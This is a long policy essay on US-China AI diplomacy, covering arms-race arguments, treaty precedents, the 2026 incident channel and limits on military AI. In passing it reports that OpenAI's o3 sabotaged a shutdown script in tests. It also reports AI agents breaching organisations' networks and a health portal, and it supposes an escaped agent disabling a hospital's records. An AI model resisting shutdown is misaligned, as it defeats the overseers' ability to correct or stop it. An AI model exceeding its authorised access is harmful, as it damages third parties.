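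Secrecy is a problem without an agreement too, because American officials already have to guess how fast Chinese laboratories are moving. Even incomplete inspections might give them more information than they have now. But Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty can leave the honest party less informed, because it stops working on the banned technology while the cheat continues to learn. That is a serious drawback if the ban covers research, but not if it covers only the largest training runs.

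Beijing might gain from talks without signing anything. Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral AI governance an "attack vector", because a country that is behind can use it to demand shared technology and impose regulatory delays on the leader. Their example is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025 and launched in Shanghai a year later, as The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports. Less than four months after the proposal, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into about four. AND Magazine's *Beijing’s Potemkin Summit*, an opinion piece, treats a Chinese forum on global governance as an influence operation, citing the host's ties to the Communist Party's network for courting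 foreigners.

The espionage shows that China will use AI against American targets while it talks about cooperation. But the United States can stay out of WAICO and still talk directly with Beijing, and direct talks give China no vote on American rules. The more likely danger is that China will offer safety talks in exchange for chips. In a TIME article, Gewirtz and Sheehan advise Washington to keep the two issues separate.

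The greatest weakness of Dodge and Hochberg's case is that it gives little weight to accidents. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, or 7 of 100 when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They say AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", but conclude that the United States must go as quickly as possible. If AI that resists control is a real danger, going faster makes it worse whichever country is ahead. Their conclusion follows only if China is a much greater danger than the technology.

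### The Chinese case

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow the development of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a rival laboratory, endorsed it. Chinese state media responded within two days. A China Daily editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, called the proposal "a coordinated play" and accused the three men of trying to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors excited about American AI. It also objected that a safety framework excluding China "is not quite global".

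The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports.

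Beijing reasonably fears that a slowdown proposed by the country in the lead will preserve that lead, and Amodei's essay supports this fear. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. He also wants tighter curbs on Chinese developers. To Beijing, this looks like a plan for American laboratories to slow down only as much as their lead allows, while Washington stops China from using the time to catch up. Even a mutual freeze would leave American companies with far more compute, so they could pull ahead again as soon as it ended.

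However, American companies do not harm China by slowing down on their own. If Chinese laboratories keep going, the gap narrows. The export controls do hurt China, but Washington introduced the main ones almost four years before Amodei's essay.

China Daily's claim about commercial motives is better supported, and an expert in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also suspected such motives. Anthropic competes with Chinese models that cost much less, and Tom's Hardware reports that many users have switched to them. But the warning could still be true even if Anthropic has a commercial motive for making it.

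Anyone who believes in a coordinated American plan also has to explain why Washington rejected the slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese commentators interviewed in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) see no contradiction, because they say both positions aim to contain China. If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, nothing the United States does about speed could show good faith. The commentators are right, though, that Amodei and Johnson both want their country to stay ahead.

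Chinese critics also treat export controls as proof of hostile intent. In June 2026, Washington extended its restrictions from chips to models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, report that the government told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. Wang and Zhang call the order an echo of the Cold War. Dodge and Hochberg also object to the order because they think it was vague and set a standard against jailbreaks that no advanced language model could meet.

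Distillation is another grievance. A commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, complained that Americans call distillation standard practice when their own companies do it and an attack when Chinese companies do. The Straits Times' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026) reports that the commentary also offered "constructive and professional" discussions with the United States.

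American officials can reply that they restrict chips because China is a military rival, and that a government acting out of fear would do this as readily as an aggressive one. This is the security dilemma again. The practical risk for Beijing is that it could accept a limit on its models while still depending on American chips, and Washington could then cut off the supply.

None of this means that Beijing rejects restraint in principle. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework. The body warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and said that AI might advance faster than humans can control it. Amodei had given the same warning two days earlier. In February, China Daily had published an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in *Superintelligence development* (2026),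 with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. On 23 September, China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) was milder than the editorial and discussed how to govern AI effectively.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements supporting international AI governance, including China's 2023 call for a United Nations institution. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for promising signals. The statements are only weak evidence against Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants an agreement only for its own advantage, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same things.

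### What past agreements show

Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control to show that dictatorships cheat on agreements. Chinese negotiators can cite agreements that the United States abandoned. Both sets of cases are real, but their details matter more than how many there are.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most discouraging precedent. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992, President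 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and covers a technology with many civilian uses. An AI agreement without inspections would have the same weakness. But a biological laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, whereas a frontier training run needs a very large number of chips and a great deal of electricity, so cheating on AI might be easier to spot. Undetected cheating could also do more harm than the Soviet biological weapons programme, which never changed the balance of power because that still rested on nuclear weapons.

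The Soviet Union did worse when its violations were visible. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of a violation, which does not fit Durns's picture of officials who keep quiet about failing agreements. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the station. By contrast, Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. An AI agreement would need governments prepared to respond to violations as well as detect them.

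A closer precedent is the pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015 that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The following June, the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, and the hackers may have become better at hiding. By late 2018, American officials said that China was violating the pledge, and prosecutors charged two more men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

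The pledge may have helped for a while, especially since Washington had threatened sanctions shortly before. But it had no inspections, and by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, which probably left Beijing with less to lose by breaking it. The pledge also banned spying for companies but not for the state, and an investigator who finds a break-in can't easily tell which it was. A promise to use AI only for civilian purposes would have the same flaw, but a limit on the size of training runs would avoid it because the limit applies whatever the model is for.

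China's best example of the United States abandoning an agreement is the Iran nuclear deal. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump pulled out and restored the sanctions in May 2018, objecting that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits.

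The Iran nuclear deal failed even though verification worked. A ratified treaty would have been harder to abandon, but the United States has left those too. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, using a legal exit clause both times. China would have to trust every future American president if it permanently gave up something such as a chip factory. If it only paused AI training, it could start again when Washington left, as Iran did with enrichment.

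The Iran deal also poses a problem for the category error argument. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, yet negotiators capped both the number of centrifuges that make it and the amount Iran could keep, and inspectors could count them. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, though capping them would not stop anyone from copying an existing model.

### Which kinds of cooperation survive

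The objections apply very differently to an incident channel, to exchanges about safety and to a cap on development.

| Objection | Incident channel | Safety exchanges | Cap on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay helps the country that is behind | No effect | No effect | Defeats a common ceiling, but not a freeze |
| Inspectors can't count AI as they count missiles | No effect | No effect | Defeats a cap on "AI weapons" and complicates one on compute |
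| Civilian research feeds the military | No effect | Defeats joint model-building, but not talks about testing | Little effect |
| Secrecy makes cheating easier | Makes a warning harder to believe | Little effect | Defeats any cap without strong verification |
| Talks become a source of leverage | Either side can cut the line | Manageable if chips stay off the agenda | Serious, since each side can demand a price |
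| A freeze preserves the American lead | No effect | No effect | Defeats a freeze that gives China nothing in return |
| Export controls show hostile intent | No effect | Hard to include blacklisted companies | Serious while Washington controls chip supplies |
| Washington leaves agreements | Little effect | Little effect | Defeats permanent concessions, but not a pause |

An American who sees every contact with Beijing as an opening for attack would reject all three columns. But governments that expect the worst of each other can still want a way to prevent an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when neither had much reason to trust the other.

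Gewirtz and Sheehan similarly argue in Prothom Alo that safety exchanges need neither trust nor reciprocity, because each country is safer if the other keeps control of its AI. They would begin with tests for abilities that neither government wants a model to have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or escaping human oversight. Dodge and Hochberg's warning about diffusion still applies to the most sensitive testing techniques.

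Either government could also abuse an incident channel, for example by blaming a deliberate cyberattack on an escaped AI agent. Gewirtz and Sheehan acknowledge that the two countries would have to work out how to confirm that an incident was unauthorised, and that China often closes crisis lines, or refuses to use them, when tension is highest. They suggest putting the first message in writing, because Chinese officials decide through committees and written documents, and because nobody would then have to pick up a telephone. A government that receives a warning can keep its defences up while it checks the story, so a false warning need not do much harm. By contrast, a government that honours a cap while its rival secretly trains a larger model may not find out until it has fallen behind.

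## What have US-China talks on AI achieved?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, the kind of AI cooperation that mutual suspicion threatens least. Reaching that agreement took nearly three years, and for most of that time the two governments held no official talks on AI. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

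### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the US said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results as modest.

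Part of the trouble was a mismatch in who attended, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the delegation, and the ministries that deal with science and industry only supported it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing also saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, whereas Washington wanted to manage particular dangers from AI. If that is right, China could achieve its purpose just by holding the meeting, but the Americans needed answers that diplomats couldn't give.

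The talks never had a second session. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the channel lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how Washington had staffed the channel. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue said the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and didn't seem very interested.

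Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a powerful new model. Officials said alarm about it in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This gives some support to Graylin and Triolo, who had argued that shared dangers could bring the two countries together. But it took a frightening model produced by the race that Graylin and Triolo wanted to end.

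The two presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Zhu's report for China Daily (*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Xiao (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026) called the decision significant and thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

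Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge on the American side, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng as his counterpart. Each can speak for his president, which fixes one fault of the Geneva meeting, but neither is an AI specialist. Both men also run the trade negotiations, so the same officials handle AI, tariffs and chips, although Gewirtz and Sheehan had advised Washington to keep safety talks separate from export controls.

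Triolo expected little from the first round. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that he told Reuters the officials would probably try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent and He met on the weekend of 19 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

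The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" so that the two countries can "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). They were to hold the next exchange by November and set up a separate communication channel for "SI incidents". The fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

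The White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. But China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence".

This wording may be a harmless courtesy to the president, but it might cause trouble later. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any system that has escaped a test so far. A Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could therefore say that it involved only ordinary AI. The published text doesn't define "incident" either, so both words in "SI incident" are open to dispute.

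### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, which would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Such an exchange would go further than a warning channel, because better testing could prevent some of the accidents that the channel is meant to report.

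China's official news agency, Xinhua, covered the speech. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) report that Bessent talked about "artificial intelligence" but leave out both the testing exchange and the alert channel. This was one short article about a gala dinner, so the omissions may mean nothing.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, the gap in the export controls that McGuire had complained about. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore drafting new limits on Chinese computing while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Beijing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures,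 but the summit went ahead, so talks between the two presidents, at least, can survive new chip controls.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, though the Chinese summary included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

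The Americans described a bigger result. Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says this was new for a president who had long resisted regulation, but notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

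| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits, compare testing methods, prevent misunderstandings | Guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Result of the Shenzhen meeting | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | More communication and cooperation on AI |

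The American account contains promises that the Chinese one lacks, though the two don't contradict each other. Trump and Bessent were speaking to reporters after a trip that had produced few other results, and both had reasons to make the conversation sound productive. The guardrails are best treated as an American description of what Xi said until Beijing confirms them or the two governments publish a text.

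It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. English-language reports of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. That conversation lasted an hour and also covered farm goods, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

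The trade talks have gone further than the AI talks. The presidents created a Board of Trade after the May summit, and China's commerce ministry announced that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The board's task is to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and it has a working group on agriculture. The same two leaders, with largely the same officials, can evidently build a working institution within six months when they agree on its purpose.

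### How an incident channel would work

The US government's broadcaster, VOA, asked several experts what a channel would need. Their answers are easiest to follow with an example.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables the patient records system, so surgeons have to cancel operations. Nobody at the company intended this or knows about it at first.

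Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules would work poorly in the example. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident, so Beijing could hear from the hospital on Monday. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but only counts from when the developer discovers the incident. The report would also go to California officials or local police, who have no channel for contacting Beijing.

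In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. At that speed, the company in the example would identify its agent on Wednesday of the second week, and the US government might find out on Thursday. By then, Chinese investigators would have had ten days to trace the attack to American servers and draw their own conclusions.

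The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, because the victim often knows first, and warnings alone would fail in the case that matters most. If Chinese officials asked on Tuesday whether an American company had lost control of an agent, Washington could ask the few companies that run such capable systems to search their logs. If the search took two days, Beijing would have its answer that Thursday, a week earlier than if it had waited for a warning.

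The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow who had proposed an emergency line in the dialogue with Tsinghua, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gives a hospital as an example. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach in the US or China would meet Triolo's threshold, but it might not meet Chan's if the agent did no damage.

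A low threshold for using the channel gives earlier warning but could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them carefully. If the channel is kept for emergencies, warnings may come too late to prevent harm. The governments could avoid this choice by having technical staff exchange routine notices of break-ins, while ministers handle only cases that endanger lives or essential services.

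Melanie Sisson, another Brookings fellow, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The sender needs to make clear which kind it is reporting, because the receiver will want different things in response. The hospital needs to know how to keep the agent out in either case, but after an attack by criminals it also needs help finding them.

Triolo expects each country to need dedicated technical staff to read the messages, perhaps at its existing AI safety institute or at a new regulator. Someone would have to be on duty around the clock, since Monday morning in Washington is Monday night in Beijing. In the example, the American office might send the network addresses the agent was using, the time it got out, and whether the company had shut it down. None of this information would reveal how the model works, but the hospital's engineers could use the addresses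 to block the agent within minutes.

Proving that the attack was an accident is harder. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and the most convincing evidence would be the most sensitive. The company could show Chinese investigators the agent's instructions and its full record of reasoning, but a competitor could also learn a good deal about the system from them. The company could instead hand over only the commands that the agent sent to the hospital. The hospital's servers will have recorded the same commands, so investigators could check that the two records match without learning anything new about the model. A match would show that the Americans had found the right agent, but it would not rule out that someone had ordered the attack.

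Finally, some incidents have to go to national leaders. Sisson says they should hear quickly about any that affect the command and control of nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance. An incident at a hospital in Chengdu would not normally qualify, but if the agent was still spreading and patients were dying, Xi would probably want to hear from Trump rather than an engineer.

### Earlier crisis lines

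Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 was in fact a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both governments wanted something faster that still left a written record. The operators sent each other test messages every hour.

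The hotline was once used for much the same purpose as an AI channel. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to investigate, not to join the fighting. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have misread the movement. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were, while an American president may not know for days that an AI agent has escaped.

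A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer legal model than the hotline, which made notification possible but did not require it. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The AI channel has no published rule requiring notification in defined circumstances.

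The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 changed how American and Soviet warships behaved as well as how they communicated. The ships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set signals for dangerous manoeuvres. Senior officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, although the fleets confronted each other in the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

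The 1972 agreement was a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting capability. It didn't limit how many ships either country could build, and both navies kept growing stronger under it. An equivalent for AI might require companies to keep tests of hacking agents off the live internet, or to mark agents so that their developer can be identified. Rules like these would prevent some accidents instead of helping the two governments explain them afterwards.

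China's record with crisis lines is worse than the Soviet Union's. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. American officials tried for about twelve hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused the call, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for one.

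These two failures had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials may have had no instructions from their leaders, and permanent technical staff with authority to answer would help with that. In 2023, China refused to respond in order to show anger, and no channel design can prevent that kind of refusal.

Some American analysts think Beijing keeps crisis lines weak on purpose, because reliable communication would let American forces operate near China with less fear. If so, the motive applies less to AI, because China doesn't deter the United States by leaving it unsure whether a Chinese AI agent has hacked an American hospital by accident. Beijing might still stay silent out of embarrassment, or because officials were waiting for a committee to agree on an answer.

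The closest precedent between the two countries is discouraging. When Obama and Xi made their 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, they also agreed to hold regular talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline for disputes over requests for help. The talks took place three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration replaced them with a new forum, which met once, in October 2017. Like the Geneva channel, the forum depended on one administration's interest. Bessent and Trump will both leave office by January 2029, so a channel that runs through them personally could also lapse unless permanent staff take it over first.

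### Unofficial talks and the Shanghai organisation

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while officials weren't. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued, and the Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, scientists at a meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on a list of red lines, though they had no power to bind either government. They agreed, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help build weapons of mass destruction.

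Unofficial proposals that resemble later government policy are easy to find, but the resemblance does not show that Track 2 talks caused the policy. For example, Xiao recommended exchanges on safety testing and a communication mechanism for AI incidents before the September summit, and Bessent later announced both. American officials, however, were already considering an emergency channel in May for their own reasons, and hotlines are an old idea.

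Unofficial talks are more likely to help governments prepare to negotiate. Participants learn which words the other side uses and which proposals it will reject immediately. Some then advise officials or explain the talks to the public, as Chan and Xiao both do. This probably saves time once governments want an agreement, but it couldn't make them want one. Years of unofficial meetings didn't bring the official dialogue back in 2025, when Washington wasn't interested.

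China has also been building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it mainly as a way to spread AI to developing countries and coordinate rules and standards. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, its clearest achievement was its launch about four months earlier, but that was too little time to judge it by results.

The US and China are unlikely to negotiate through WAICO. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. The organisation could still matter for smaller countries, which the bilateral talks leave out. Those countries also suffer when agents escape, as Australia did, and the incident channel's published terms provide for warning only Washington and Beijing.

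### How much can talks deliver?

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can support. He says any cooperation on AI is difficult because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Although he wants much tighter export controls, he still sees some value in dialogue, because it could help each government understand the risks and would build some confidence.

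Others friendlier to cooperation have similar expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation. Xiao, writing from Beijing, has called a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers to work on narrow issues where the two countries' interests overlap. Gewirtz and Sheehan would also start with what the two governments can manage now.

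The people who follow these talks most closely disagree less about what the talks can achieve than about how much that is worth. A small agreement may lead to larger ones if officials learn to work together. It may also become a substitute for them, because each president can point to the dialogue as an achievement and change nothing else. Nothing after 2024 built on the Geneva talks. The current talks have stronger backing from both leaders, who were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in Miami in December. But they have not yet produced a published text beyond the September announcements.

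McGuire may be wrong about where the limit lies, because it has moved before. In early 2026 the Trump administration had no AI dialogue with China and showed little interest in one, but within weeks of Mythos it was exploring a channel. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, but by November he was announcing joint ones. A worse accident could change his position again, though it could also end the talks if one country decided that the other had caused it deliberately.

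The talks look most successful when judged as crisis prevention. Both governments have accepted that an AI accident in one country could look like an attack from the other, and have agreed in principle to warn each other. But if the hospital in Chengdu lost its records tomorrow, Chinese officials would have no publicly known office to contact and no agreed definition for deciding whether the incident qualified for a warning. They would probably go through the embassy, as they could have done before September.

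There is less evidence of progress on making AI safer during the competition. Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods, which is close to the dialogue on common standards that Graylin and Triolo recommended. Neither government has reported that American and Chinese testers have compared methods. EconoTimes' unanswered questions about staffing also apply here, because comparing methods requires people who test models rather than trade negotiators.

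The talks have done nothing to slow AI development. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the joint guardrails. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks together while keeping its technological advantage (quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

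## Can the two countries limit military uses of AI?

The most specific promise Bessent brought back from Shenzhen was about military AI, but he worded it in more than one way. He told CNBC that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Later in the interview, according to AsiaOne, he said both countries agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone's choice to fire on a single truck. The last would cover only the launch of a major operation, so a general could order an invasion and leave every later shot to machines without breaking the promise. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military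 AI* (2026).

### How AI could make a war more likely

Nuclear command includes the sensors that detect an attack, the people who decide how to respond and the links that carry their orders. A missile fired across the Pacific takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

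AI could help an officer like Petrov by checking more sensors, or it could mislead him. Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a severe crisis, with a one in 1,000 chance of attack each day, about 91 per cent of alarms would be real. If a rushed AI upgrade raised the false alarm rate to one day in 1,000, only about 50 per cent would be real. A president who didn't know about the change would still make the decision, but would trust the warning far too much.

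Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all. The two countries face the competitive pressure that Capri described as a prisoner's dilemma, because a drone that waits for permission to fire may lose to one that doesn't. If American and Chinese drones met near Taiwan with orders to fire when threatened, they could exchange shots before anyone in either capital knew they had met.

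Decision-support systems suggest what to attack but leave the final choice to a person. If software proposes 20 targets an hour, an officer has three minutes to check each one, but only 18 seconds if the army wants to match a rival that handles 200. Human checks failed even without modern AI during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and had been trained to trust the system.

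In cyber operations, AI can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can work out what an intruder is trying to do. An AI agent that enters a military network to steal plans may look the same as one preparing to disable the network. This is most dangerous if the network also carries nuclear orders, because the country that owns it may fear losing the ability to retaliate. Intelligence agencies carry out much state hacking, so a promise about "military decisions" might not cover it.

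### The 2024 nuclear statement

Biden and Xi made the clearest commitment on any of these uses when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording is too vague to prohibit any specific military use.

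The leaders signed no treaty or joint document. Each government put the nuclear commitment in its own account of the meeting, and BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the Chinese summary echoed the American one. The commitment is therefore political and has no legal force. It does not define "human control" or set a penalty for violations.

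Even so, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important step and the first such statement by the two countries, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project. It came while official nuclear talks were stalled. The AI talks in Geneva that May are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions either.

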